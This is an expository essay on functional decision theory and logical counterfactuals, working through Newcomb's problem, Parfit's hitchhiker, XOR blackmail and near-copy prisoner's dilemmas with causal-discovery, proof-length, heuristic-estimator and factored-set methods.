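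This defence also requires the predictor to derive her output. A predictor that judges people by their faces relies on an earlier fact about how people with such faces tend to choose. That fact has arrows to both the prediction and her choice. If she sets her output, she cuts the arrow into it and leaves the prediction unchanged, so she takes both boxes. This may be the right verdict. Neal suggests that FDT perhaps recommends taking both when the predictor relies on categories. A defender who wants her to take only B could say that she should set the earlier fact instead, since the part of her that decides simple problems is much smaller than the whole person and may operate in many other people. The defender would then have to show that this shared part explains how people with such faces tend to choose.

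*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* changes when the agent decides. She runs an inductor for a short while, uses its prices to choose a policy, then runs it for much longer and does what the policy prescribes. Suppose she chooses her policy on day 10, the predictor stops on day 100, and she acts on day 1,000. On day 10 she does not know the prediction but expects it to match her policy, so she chooses to take only B. The predictor has time to work out which policy she chose. On day 1,000 she can see that B is full, and she still takes only B. Her decision now comes before the prediction in logical time, so the order agrees with FDT's arrow.

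This is a good answer if she knows roughly how quick the predictor is. If the predictor stops on day 5, she has to choose by day 4, when her prices are worse. The post calls the method a "dirty trick" because it offers no principle for choosing the day. *Predictable Exploration* considers adding further stages, in which the agent decides how to decide, but someone would still have to choose the earliest stage to trust. The method also abandons the logical intervention, since the agent instead conditions on her policy in an early state of ignorance, much as an updateless follower of EDT would.

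### Rearranged proofs and simultaneous copies

Two reasoners can prove the same theorems in different orders. In the Newcomb program where the predictor calls `simulate`, one reasoner might run `choose`, find that it returns "both," and infer the output of `simulate` from a proof that the functions match. Another might run `simulate` and infer the output of `choose`. If each reasoner drew an arrow from the earlier result to the later one, the prediction would depend on the choice in the first graph, and the choice would depend on the prediction in the second. An agent who used the first graph would take only B, and an agent who used the second would take both boxes.

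Using the shortest proofs would remove some of this arbitrariness, but a proof's length depends on the axioms. A comment on *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* points out that mathematicians add useful theorems to the statements they start from. If Gödel's theorem were added, the 9,900-line proof in the example above might shrink to 150 lines. The score for "she gets $10" would then fall from 0.99 to 150/250 = 0.6, although neither the agent nor the payoffs had changed.

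The commenter accepts that counterfactuals depend on the mind that considers them, and suggests measuring distance by how soon a particular search procedure finds a proof. This fits the history of set theory, where mathematicians reasoned sensibly from axioms that allowed a short proof of a contradiction, because they had not yet found that proof. *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* reaches a similar view, that each level of processing power has its own version of a decision problem and none is the correct one. An agent's search procedure can therefore affect which graph she uses when choosing between boxes, and how much money she gets.

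Exact copies raise a problem even when everyone agrees on the order of derivation. Two identical programs with identical inputs reach their outputs at the same step, so neither output is upstream of the other. If the graph has a separate variable for each output and arrows can come only from the order of derivation, each agent treats the other's act as fixed and defects. FDT avoids this by giving both acts a single parent, but it does so because the programs compute the same function, regardless of when they finish.

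Near-copies compute slightly different functions, so this reason does not cover them. Suppose an agent and her near-copy almost always choose alike, but the near-copy's program takes one step longer than hers. If the order of derivation determines the arrow's direction, the arrow runs from her output to his. She expects her choice to affect his, so she cooperates. He regards her choice as settled, so he defects and gets 3 while she gets 0. If a programmer added two useless steps to her program, their roles would be reversed.

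## Reading the arrows off independence and shared information

The near-copies swap roles because the arrow between them depends on timing. Pearl's methods for learning a causal graph from data rely only on which variables are independent of which others, so they work without information about timing.

Suppose someone has years of records about the garden but doesn't know what affects what. She finds that in the wet season it rains on 60% of days whether or not the sprinkler is on. But on wet-season days when the pavement is wet, the chance of rain is 0.60/0.68, or 88%, and it falls back to 60% if she learns that the sprinkler was on. If two variables are independent until a third is known, both usually have arrows to the third, so she concludes that rain and the sprinkler affect the pavement. She assumes that the independence comes from the graph and is not a coincidence of the numbers,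 which is called *faithfulness*.

The records don't determine which way the arrows between the season, the rain and the sprinkler point. They fit a graph in which the season affects both the rain and the sprinkler. They fit equally well if the rain affects the season, which affects the sprinkler, or if the sprinkler affects the season, which affects the rain. If the last graph were correct, turning on the sprinkler could end the wet season. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008) note in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition* that tests of independence seldom rule out all but one graph.

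### Testing a guessed graph

*Operationalizing FDT* applies the same test to logical facts. The agent first draws a graph that seems right to her. She then checks whether her probabilities for the facts show the independences that the graph implies, and revises the graph until they do. If she is nearly certain of some of the facts, she has to return to an earlier state of ignorance or use a different measure of dependence.

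The post acknowledges that the first step relies on intuition and that a proper formalisation would do without it. In Newcomb's problem, this first guess can decide the outcome. Once Fiona knows the prediction, her output gives her no further information about box B. Three graphs imply this:

- Her output affects the prediction, which affects the box.
- The prediction affects both her output and the box.
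- The box affects the prediction, which affects her output.

Fiona takes only B if she uses the first graph, but takes both with either of the others, because setting her output then doesn't change what is in the box.

The post's footnotes offer two replies to this difficulty. The first is that its author cares only about the part of causality that consists of rules about conditional independence. This doesn't help Fiona, since the three graphs imply the same rules but lead to different acts. The second, more promising reply is that real causal graphs contain so many variables that if X does not cause Y, some dependence among them will probably show it. In some versions of Newcomb's problem, adding one variable, whether the predictor has made a mistake, is enough.

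### Proofs that share steps

The post's alternative measure is for agents who already know the facts. It comes from Kolmogorov complexity, where K(X) is the length of the shortest program that produces X. The *algorithmic mutual information* of X and Y is

K(X) + K(Y) − K(X,Y),

which is the length someone saves by describing X and Y together. If two people have the same list of 1,000 random bits, each list takes about 1,000 bits to describe, and so do both lists together. The lists therefore share about 1,000 bits.

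Janzing and Schölkopf use this measure to look for causal links between single objects, which offer no repeated observations to correlate. If two texts share a lot of information, one author probably drew on the other or both drew on a third. Their *algorithmic Markov condition* restates the usual requirement on causal graphs in terms of shared information. Given the shortest description of its direct causes, an object shares no information with anything that is not one of its effects.

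A long match can wrongly suggest that two people communicated. If both are asked for 1,000 binary digits and write 110010010000111111…, they may simply have thought of π, whose binary digits begin this way. A short program can produce those digits, so the two lists share little information despite their length.

Most mathematical facts of interest to an FDT agent have short descriptions, like the digits of π, because a program's output never takes much longer to describe than the program and its input, however long the program runs. *Operationalizing FDT* therefore compares the facts' shortest proofs instead of the facts themselves. Two facts are linked if the shortest proof of both is shorter than their separate shortest proofs combined. The comparison must use the length of the written proofs, not the length of the programs that find them, because a short program can find even a very long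 proof by trying every possible proof in turn.

Suppose it takes a million lines to prove what Fiona's function outputs, and another million to prove what the predictor's program outputs. If a 50-line proof shows that the two outputs always match, proving both takes only 1,000,050 lines, so the proofs share 999,950 lines. This link remains after Fiona learns her output, which the post counts as the proposal's great advantage.

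Shared length is the same in both directions, so it can't show which way an arrow runs between two facts alone, but with three facts it sometimes can. Suppose it takes a million lines to prove whether a certain remote digit of π is even, another million to do the same for a remote digit of the square root of 2, and the only way to find out whether the two digits have the same parity is to work out both. The proofs about the two digits share nothing, but each shares a million lines with the proof about the comparison. Anyone who knows whether the parities match can derive one digit's parity from the other's in a line. This is the same pattern as with the rain, the sprinkler and the pavement, so the arrows run from the digits to the comparison.

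Computing time might also indicate a direction. Janzing and Schölkopf mention a model in which it is easy to compute the probabilities of an effect from its cause but very hard to do the reverse. Similarly, multiplying two large primes is much quicker than recovering them from their product, which could be a reason to draw the arrow from the primes to the product. In Fiona's case, though, the 50-line proof makes it as easy to derive the prediction from her output as to derive her output from the prediction.

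How much two proofs share also depends on what counts as background. The genomes of two unrelated people share a lot because both people are human. To test whether two people are related, Janzing and Schölkopf would measure what their genomes share beyond a description of a typical human genome. Likewise, two proofs that use the same difficult theorem share its whole proof, unless the agent treats the theorem as already known. An agent who adds a theorem to her background knowledge might therefore have to delete an arrow.

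One reader commented that the post's measure covers only positive dependence. In probability, A and B can also be negatively dependent, meaning they occur together less often than if they were independent. A reply pointed out that a proof of A can't make B harder to prove. Writing one proof after the other proves both, so a proof of both need never be appreciably longer than the two separate proofs combined.

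The reply explains why the measure is never negative, but the reader was right that this is a limitation. Suppose an agent plays the prisoner's dilemma against an opponent whose program runs hers and does the opposite. The proofs of their outputs share almost everything, just as they would if he copied her, so the measure detects a link in both cases. But she gets 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting against the copier, and 0 for cooperating and 3 for defecting against the contrarian. To choose well, she needs the structural equation for his act as well as the arrow.

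### Estimates from heuristic arguments

*Operationalizing FDT* proposes extending the measure from proofs to heuristic arguments, since people can be very confident of a mathematical claim without a proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) studies heuristic arguments that treat two things as independent until someone finds a connection. For example, near one million, about 1 in 14 whole numbers is prime. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were independent, both would be true for about 1 in 190 values of x. Known connections, chiefly that x + 2 is odd whenever x is, raise this estimate by about 30%.

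The same default estimate is badly wrong for x and x + 1, because one of them is always even and so they are never both prime when x is above 2. This connection lowers the estimate to zero, which is the negative dependence the reader wanted to express.

Christiano, Neyman and Xu want a *heuristic estimator*, a program that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments about it and returns a best guess. They list six properties it should have, such as respecting proofs and ignoring irrelevant arguments, and know of no estimator that has them all. A logical inductor is not a substitute, because it could learn to rely on heuristic arguments only after they had predicted well.

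Later work treats the set of arguments as a state of knowledge. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102, and so on through √120. With no information about the digits, the estimate should be 20 × 4.5 = 90. Given a proof that the first digit is 5, it should rise to 90.5. Given proofs for all twenty digits, it should be 78, the correct sum.

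An agent could use such an estimator to set aside some of what she knows, by giving it the 50-line proof that the predictor's program matches hers and leaving out the million-line calculation of her output. The estimator should then treat her output and the prediction as uncertain but perfectly correlated. This would be more precise than returning to an earlier state of mind, but she would have to decide which arguments to leave out, and the result would still be a correlation without a direction.

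It may also be hard to build a good estimator. One principle in the 2024 paper is that an estimator should not be able to predict its own errors. The paper uses the average product of several correlated, normally distributed quantities as a test case, and proves that computing estimates of a simple kind with suitably unpredictable errors is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check.

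### An arrow from the pattern of mistakes

Ordinary causal graphs handle deterministic rules badly because such rules create misleading independences, for example when a computer learns a logic program from data. Garrabrant (2021) developed an alternative that allows some variables to be functions of others in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) restated and extended it in *Factored space models*.

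A factored space uses a set of independent *factors*, such as separate coin tosses, instead of a graph, and every variable is a function of these factors. A variable's *history* is the smallest set of factors that determines it. Two variables are *structurally independent* if their histories have no factor in common, and X is *before* Y if Y's history contains all of X's. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that two variables are structurally independent exactly when they are statistically independent for every choice of the factors' probabilities. In a factored space built from an ordinary causal graph, one variable is strictly before another exactly when a path of arrows leads from the first to the second.

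Garrabrant shows how to infer this order from probabilities, and his method applies to Newcomb's problem. Let X be 1 if Fiona's function outputs "take both," and suppose she gives this a probability of 0.3. Let Z be 1 if the predictor makes a mistake, with probability 0.1, and suppose she thinks mistakes are independent of her output. Let Y be 1 if the prediction is "both." Then Y = X xor Z, meaning that Y is 1 when exactly one of X and Z is 1.

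| Output | Mistake? | Prediction | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | No | Both | 0.27 |
| Both | Yes | Only B | 0.03 |
| Only B | No | Only B | 0.63 |
| Only B | Yes | Both | 0.07 |

The prediction is "both" with probability 0.27 + 0.07 = 0.34. If Fiona learns that it is "both," her probability of a mistake rises from 0.1 to 0.07/0.34, or about 0.21. So mistakes are independent of her output but not of the prediction. It follows that X is before Y:

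1. Y and Z together determine X, so every factor in X's history is also in Y's or Z's.
2. X and Z are independent, so their histories have no factor in common. All of X's factors must therefore be in Y's history.
3. By the same reasoning, all of Z's factors are in Y's history. Z can vary, so it has at least one factor, and X does not share it. Y's history is therefore larger than X's.

This argument doesn't use the fact that the predictor finished first. Like the garden example, it assumes that the independence is not a coincidence.

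Another of Janzing and Schölkopf's ideas supports the same direction. They reject a causal hypothesis if the probabilities of the cause share information with the rule that leads from cause to effect. From output to prediction, Fiona's beliefs can be described with two unrelated numbers, 0.3 and 0.1. From prediction to output, the description takes three numbers, which are 0.34 for the prediction and about 0.79 and 0.05 for her taking both, depending on the prediction. These three numbers are related because they all come from 0.3 and 0.1.

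The method can also distinguish Newcomb's predictor from the one that looks at eye colour. Suppose each predicts the choices of 1,000 people. In the first case, 300 people take both boxes and 700 take only B, and the predictor is wrong about 10% of each group. In the second, the predictor predicts "both" for the 300 people with blue eyes and "only B" for the 700 with brown eyes, and 10% of each group do the opposite.

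| Share of predictions that are wrong | Newcomb's predictor | Predictor that looks at eyes |
|---|---|---|
| Among people who take both | 10% | 21% |
| Among people who take only B | 10% | 5% |
| Among predictions of "both" | 21% | 10% |
| Among predictions of "only B" | 5% | 10% |

The first predictor's mistakes are independent of the choice, so the choice is before the prediction. The second predictor's mistakes are independent of the prediction, so the prediction is before the choice. The earlier graphs of eye colour, choice and prediction could not show this difference because they had no variable for whether the prediction was right.

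The difference disappears if half the people choose each option. Mistakes are then independent of both the choice and the prediction, as in the original version of the eye-colour case. The three variables are pairwise independent, although any two determine the third. No set of factors has this structure, because each variable's history would have to lie within the combined histories of the other two without overlapping either one.

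Garrabrant and colleagues regard such independences as accidents of the probabilities. If two coins are fair, whether they match is independent of how the first one lands. If the second coin instead lands heads 51% of the time, this is no longer true. (The paper makes the first coin unfair, which would leave this independence intact.) The two coins remain independent of each other however unfair they are.

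But an agent has only one set of probabilities at a time and cannot always tell which independences are accidents. Garrabrant had hoped to infer logical causality from a logical inductor's prices, and thinks factored sets are much closer to allowing this than Pearl's graphs, though still far from ready. A major obstacle is that a logical inductor is likely to produce many cases that resemble fair coins. For example, it would assign a price of about 50 cents to one remote digit of π being even, to another being even, and to their parities matching. Comparing proofs works better here because it gave arrows from the digits to the comparison without using probabilities.

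### Whether the arrow supports an intervention

Nobody can test the arrow from Fiona's output to the prediction by intervening, though they could with the sprinkler. Garrabrant suggests that "X is before Y" can mean that X is a more basic concept and Y is derived from it. On that reading, the arrow may only describe a convenient way to organise Fiona's beliefs.

He also gives a condition for when setting a variable makes sense. Setting a variable in a factored set means changing some factors, keeping the others and recomputing everything. A variable is *counterfactable* if its value determines the value of every factor in its history, so it is clear which factors to change. Fiona's output meets this condition if it is a factor. She sets it to "take only B," keeps the 10% chance of a mistake, and finds that this option is worth $900,000, while taking both is worth $101,000. The prediction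 is not counterfactable, because a different prediction could come from a different output or from a mistake.

Unlike Pearl's operation, this one deletes no rules, so it never produces a world in which Y differs from X xor Z. But someone has to choose the factors, and one of the factors here allows Fiona's function to have either output. The method therefore assumes that a mathematical fact can vary while the other factors stay fixed.

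Near-copies are a case where the output is not a factor. Suppose an agent's output depends on reasoning she shares with her near-copy and on a quirk of her own, while his depends on the shared reasoning and a quirk of his. Neither output is before the other, so adding useless steps to one program no longer reverses their roles. But her output is not counterfactable. If she imagines cooperating because the shared reasoning came out differently, he may cooperate too, but if she imagines a different quirk, his act stays the same. Under Garrabrant's weaker condition, an agent may ignore such ambiguities if they don't affect anything she cares about, but here the ambiguity affects her payoff.

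The dispute between Carl and Fiona has the same form. Suppose an agent's hand occasionally slips, so that she makes a different choice from the one her function outputs. Her act then depends on both her function's output and whether her hand slips. If her function outputs "take both," she can imagine taking only B in two ways. She can imagine a different output, which also changes the prediction, or she can imagine a slip, which doesn't. Fiona does the first, and Carl in effect does the second. They can agree on the factors, the probabilities and the order of the variables, so no test of independence will settle which of them is right.

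## What a logical intervention keeps and what it forgets

Suppose Carl agrees to set the output of his decision function, using the same logical graph as Fiona. They could still disagree about what to do with facts they have already observed. This question hardly arises for ordinary causes, because the effects of a choice are still in the future. Someone about to turn on a sprinkler has not yet seen its effect on the pavement. But in a logical graph, an agent may already have seen something downstream of the output she is about to set.

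### The hitchhiker who can see the town

Derek Parfit's hitchhiker is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to town if she will pay him $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. He cannot make her pay, but he detects lies with 99% accuracy. Once she is in town, CDT recommends not paying, because paying gains her nothing. EDT recommends the same, because she already knows she is safe, and paying would only be evidence that she is $1,000 poorer. An agent who knows she follows either theory cannot honestly promise to pay, so the driver almost always leaves her behind.

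Yudkowsky and Soares consider this the same problem as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, where the predictor fills B only if it expects the agent to take B alone after seeing that it is full. They suspect that people who would pay the driver but take both boxes are responding to how the two problems are described.

An observation enters Equation (4) by changing which variable the agent sets. Fiona's graph for the transparent boxes has one variable for her output when she sees that B is full and another for when she sees that it is empty. The prediction determines what she sees and therefore which variable determines her act. When she sees that B is full, she sets the "full" variable but does not hold fixed that B is full. Suppose she would take both boxes if B were empty. Setting the "full" variable to "take only B" is then worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, and setting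 it to "take both" is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She therefore takes only B and leaves the $1,000 in box A, although she can see that both boxes are full.

Yudkowsky and Soares's formula for this example includes the condition that she sees a full box, but they leave it out of their calculation. If they had applied it, taking only B would have been worth $1,000,000 and taking both $1,001,000, so she would have taken both. Schwarz thinks taking both is the rational choice because it guarantees her $1,000 more, even though most people who choose this way end up poorer. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that followers of CDT and EDT would themselves commit in advance to taking only B if they could, and that a follower of EDT would even pay for a blindfold.

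### Cutting and forgetting

*Operationalizing FDT*, which Vivek Hebbar published in March 2026, separates two steps that are easy to mistake for one. Before conditioning on a variable's new value, an agent can cut the arrows into that variable, and she can forget the values of everything downstream of it. With physical causes, forgetting makes no difference because she has observed nothing downstream. With logical facts it can make a difference, so there are four possible operations, depending on which steps she takes.

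Hebbar applies them to the hitchhiker, counting rescue as +1,000 and paying as −1. The variable "my algorithm pays" has arrows to both the rescue and the payment.

| Operation | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition only (EDT) | 999 | 1,000 | Refuse |
| Cut, then condition | 999 | 1,000 | Refuse |
| Forget, then condition | 999 | 0 | Pay |
| Cut and forget, then condition | 999 | 0 | Pay |

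An agent who remembers that she is in town treats the rescue as having happened, whichever option she considers. This assumes that she gives the driver some small chance of error. If he were infallible, an agent could not be in town and refuse to pay, so she could not condition on refusing. An agent who forgets that she is in town has to work out for each option whether the driver would have taken her. Cutting the links into her output changes nothing here, because nothing upstream of it affects her payoff.

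She also has to forget what she inferred from seeing the town. Suppose the driver is right 99% of the time and she had expected to refuse to pay. When she sees the town, she concludes that he misjudged her. If she forgets seeing the town but still believes that he misjudges her, she will calculate that paying would leave her in the desert (worth 0) and that refusing would get her rescued (worth 1,000). Pearl's usual method for counterfactuals about a particular occasion keeps such conclusions because it updates on the observations before intervening.

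### Burning $10 to stay alive

The two operations under which the agent pays the driver can lead to different choices in a puzzle based on a blackmail letter. In the original, which Yudkowsky and Soares take from Soares and Fallenstein, an agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor knows whether the rumour is true. It sends her a letter only if exactly one of two things holds: the house has no termites and she will pay $1,000 on receiving the letter, or the house has termites and she will not pay. The problem is called XOR blackmail because exactly one of these must hold.

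EDT recommends paying, because once she has the letter, paying means the house has no termites. CDT and FDT recommend refusing, for different reasons. Carl thinks if he had paid, he would still have received the letter and still have had termites, so the infallible predictor would have been wrong. Fiona thinks if her function's output had been "pay," a predictor who knew about the termites would not have sent the letter. She also refuses under both operations that include forgetting, because the letter is downstream of her output, and once she forgets the letter, her output is no evidence about termites.

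Hebbar's logical version replaces the letter with a proof. Early in life, before she had heard of any of these ideas, the agent proved that she will either die soon or burn $10, but not both. She also finds that burning the money is not upstream of her death. Suppose she values survival at $1,000,000. If she cuts and forgets, burning the money costs $10 and doesn't change her chance of dying, so she keeps the money. If she forgets without cutting, burning the money is still evidence about whatever lies upstream of her choice. Burning it then costs her $10, while keeping it costs her $1,000,000, so she burns it.

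This reasoning assumes that some earlier logical fact determines both whether she burns the money and whether she dies. But the fact that exactly one of these will happen could instead be downstream of both, just as whether two coins match depends on how each one lands. In that case, forgetting removes that fact.

| Operation | An earlier fact settles both | "Exactly one" is downstream of both |
|---|---|---|
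| Condition only (EDT) | Burn | Burn |
| Cut, then condition | Keep | Burn |
| Forget, then condition | Burn | Keep |
| Cut and forget, then condition | Keep | Keep |

Only cutting and forgetting together lead her to pay the driver and keep the $10 on either graph.

People who would keep the money can say that burning it does nothing to prevent the agent's death. David Lewis accused EDT of recommending an irrational policy of "managing the news." Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with him but argue that Newcomb's problem doesn't show this, since FDT gives the same answer there as EDT. Burning the $10 is a better example, because FDT's defenders can reject it. Hebbar adds that the agent might have wanted to commit to keeping the money before she found the proof. But if the proof is correct, she lives if she burns the money and dies if she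 doesn't, and someone with strong evidential intuitions may find that sufficient reason to burn it.

Hebbar also considers rejecting the example, because it is hard to see how the agent in it could have proved such a thing if burning the money had no influence on her death. I would not rely much on an example that gives so little detail about the proof. But the choice between the operations also matters for near-copies. If an agent and her near-copy share reasoning that is upstream of both their outputs, cutting the arrows into her output removes the connection between the outputs, and she defects. Hebbar thinks leaving the arrows in place is more likely to support cooperation with distant agents who reason similarly, but is unsure which operation to prefer.

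### Learning a fact by proof or by observation

In *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010), Gary Drescher, who devised the transparent boxes, had already asked whether "exactly one" belongs downstream. In his example, the predictor fills B if exactly one of these is true: the agent would take only B if she saw that it was full, or a certain remote digit of π is zero. The agent gives the digit a 10% chance of being zero, then sees that B is full.

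If she keeps this observation fixed, taking only B implies the digit is not zero and gives her $1,000,000, while taking both implies the digit is zero and gives her $1,001,000. She therefore takes both, as though she could choose a digit of π. If she forgets that B is full, the digit keeps its 10% chance of being zero. Assume she takes both boxes whenever B is empty. Then the expected payoff of outputting "take only B" is 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100, and the expected payoff of outputting "take both" is 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000.

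Yudkowsky suggested that if an agent learns a fact by observing something her output has already influenced, the fact should go downstream of that output. He applied this rule to the prisoner's dilemma. If someone runs the agent and her opponent separately and reports that they made the same choice, she should not treat his choice as depending on hers, because the opponent might be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it. But if she examines two programs and proves that they match before anyone has worked out what they return, she can hold the match fixed and cooperate. One reader objected that if she trusts the report, only matching outcomes are possible, so she should cooperate however the match came about. In a separate exchange under the same post, another reader said that an agent who is told her answer will match a digit of π still can't choose the digit.

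Yudkowsky admitted that his rule looked a little ad hoc, and Drescher doubted that anyone could separate mathematical reasoning from observation. If an automatic theorem prover displays a result, the agent learns a mathematical fact by looking at a screen. The predictor could also calculate from the laws of physics and the initial state of the universe that box B will be full, and tell the agent this as a theorem, so that she would know it without looking at the box.

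The rule is still useful where the source of a correlation is clear. It would also make the $10 case depend on how the proof works. If the proof calculates separately whether she burns the money and whether she dies, then compares the results, "exactly one" is downstream of her choice and she should forget it. If the proof derives "exactly one" without calculating either result, she can keep it.

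### Forgetting more than what is downstream

Forgetting downstream facts resembles updatelessness (choosing a policy without conditioning on observations), but updatelessness does not depend on logical arrows. In the classification by MacDermott and colleagues, updateless CDT has no logical arrows and still takes only box B when the boxes are transparent. Under Hebbar's operation, the agent forgets a fact only if it is downstream of her output, so what she forgets depends on the arrows.

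The two approaches differ when a relevant fact is not downstream. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* gives an example in which an agent knows a bit, 0 or 1, that a powerful predictor does not know. She can take $5 or $10. If the bit is 1, she also gets a large reward, provided the predictor expects that she would have taken the $5 if the bit had been 0. Suppose the reward is $100 and the bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Always taking $10 earns her $10. Taking $5 when the bit is 0 and $10 when it is 1 earns her an average of 0.5 × $5 + 0.5 × $110 = $57.50.

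An updateless agent who sees a 0 takes the $5. An agent who forgets only downstream facts takes the $10, because she still knows that the bit is 0 and that she therefore cannot get the reward. Hebbar accepts that his version of FDT needs a separate kind of logical updatelessness for a related problem, logical counterfactual mugging.

Using logical arrows without forgetting observations can also give surprising results. If the blackmail letter depends on the agent's output, as it does in Fiona's graph, MacDermott and colleagues' formula for updateful FDT gives EDT's answer, though they expect the two theories to disagree about the letter. Updateful FDT conditions on observations, and given that Fiona has the letter, setting her output to "pay" leaves only the possibility that the house is clean, so she pays.

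Hebbar proposes that agents never update on observations, for a different reason. Suppose a fair coin determines whether an agent wakes once (heads) or twice (tails), with no memory of the other waking. On a common view, when she wakes she should think tails twice as likely as heads. But if she also treats her decision to bet as settling what she does at both wakings, she counts the second waking again and accepts odds of 4 to 1 on tails when 2 to 1 would be fair. She avoids this double counting if she never updates. But she still has to learn from logical arguments, so she must distinguish between working out a sum herself and reading the answer off a calculator. Hebbar calls this distinction, which Drescher also doubted, arbitrary and ugly.

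### Keeping the link without the value

Someone who forgets that the pavement is wet can still know that the sprinkler makes it wet. Mathematical facts are harder to forget selectively. If an agent deletes 6288 + 1048 = 7336 from her beliefs but keeps 7336 − 1048 = 6288, she can recover the sum in one step. If she deletes both, she can still get the sum by adding the numbers again.

The hitchhiker has to forget that the driver's reasoning led him to rescue her, but remember that his reasoning leads to rescue exactly when hers leads to payment. If she knows about this link only because she worked out both results, forgetting the results removes her reason to believe in it. If she has a separate proof of the link, she can keep it, but she must not work out either result again while comparing her options. Comparing the lengths of proofs can reveal a link between facts she already knows, but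 it does not give her the probabilities she would assign without that knowledge.

*Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019) proposes erasing information until more than one choice is consistent with what remains. With transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, an agent who sees that B is full can infer that she takes only B, so to erase her choice she also has to erase the fact that B is full. She can then compare agents who take only B and get $1,000,000 with agents who take both and get $1,000.

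An agent can erase too much. In one of the post's examples, an agent who takes only B then chooses between $1,000 and $2,000, while one who takes both chooses between nothing and $10,000,000. If she erases everything about how she makes decisions, she no longer knows what she would do at the second stage, so she can't assign a definite value to either first choice. The post solves this by comparing whole plans that cover both stages. It acknowledges that the method is informal and leaves open how to decide in general what to erase.

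In *Open problem*, Benson-Tilsen says a formal solution would need a *thin prior*, a set of initial beliefs that includes the consequences of different policies and can make use of new computations, but does not absorb further logical facts as the agent calculates it more precisely. Otherwise, an agent who gives weight to worlds where a digit is even will stop doing so once she learns that it is odd, and her earlier and later selves will want different things. For ordinary uncertainty, the standard way to avoid adding unjustified information is to choose the most spread-out probabilities that fit what one knows, but nobody has found an equivalent for logical facts.

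Once a computation has finished and returned 0, there is no reliable way to find the probabilities a logical inductor would have assigned if the result had been 1, because its traders have already used the result in their bets on other sentences. Rewinding the inductor to an earlier day removes the result, but also removes everything else the traders have learned since, perhaps including how the computation's output is linked to other facts. *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors* describes a design that failed because it was updateless about which logical theory the agent was in, when it needed to be updateless about what computations return.

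*An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) works in the opposite direction. It assumes that the agent already has a trustworthy way to evaluate logical counterfactuals, and uses it to construct a substitute for updatelessness. This cannot help the hitchhiker, who must forget that she is in town before she can work out what would have happened if her algorithm had refused to pay.
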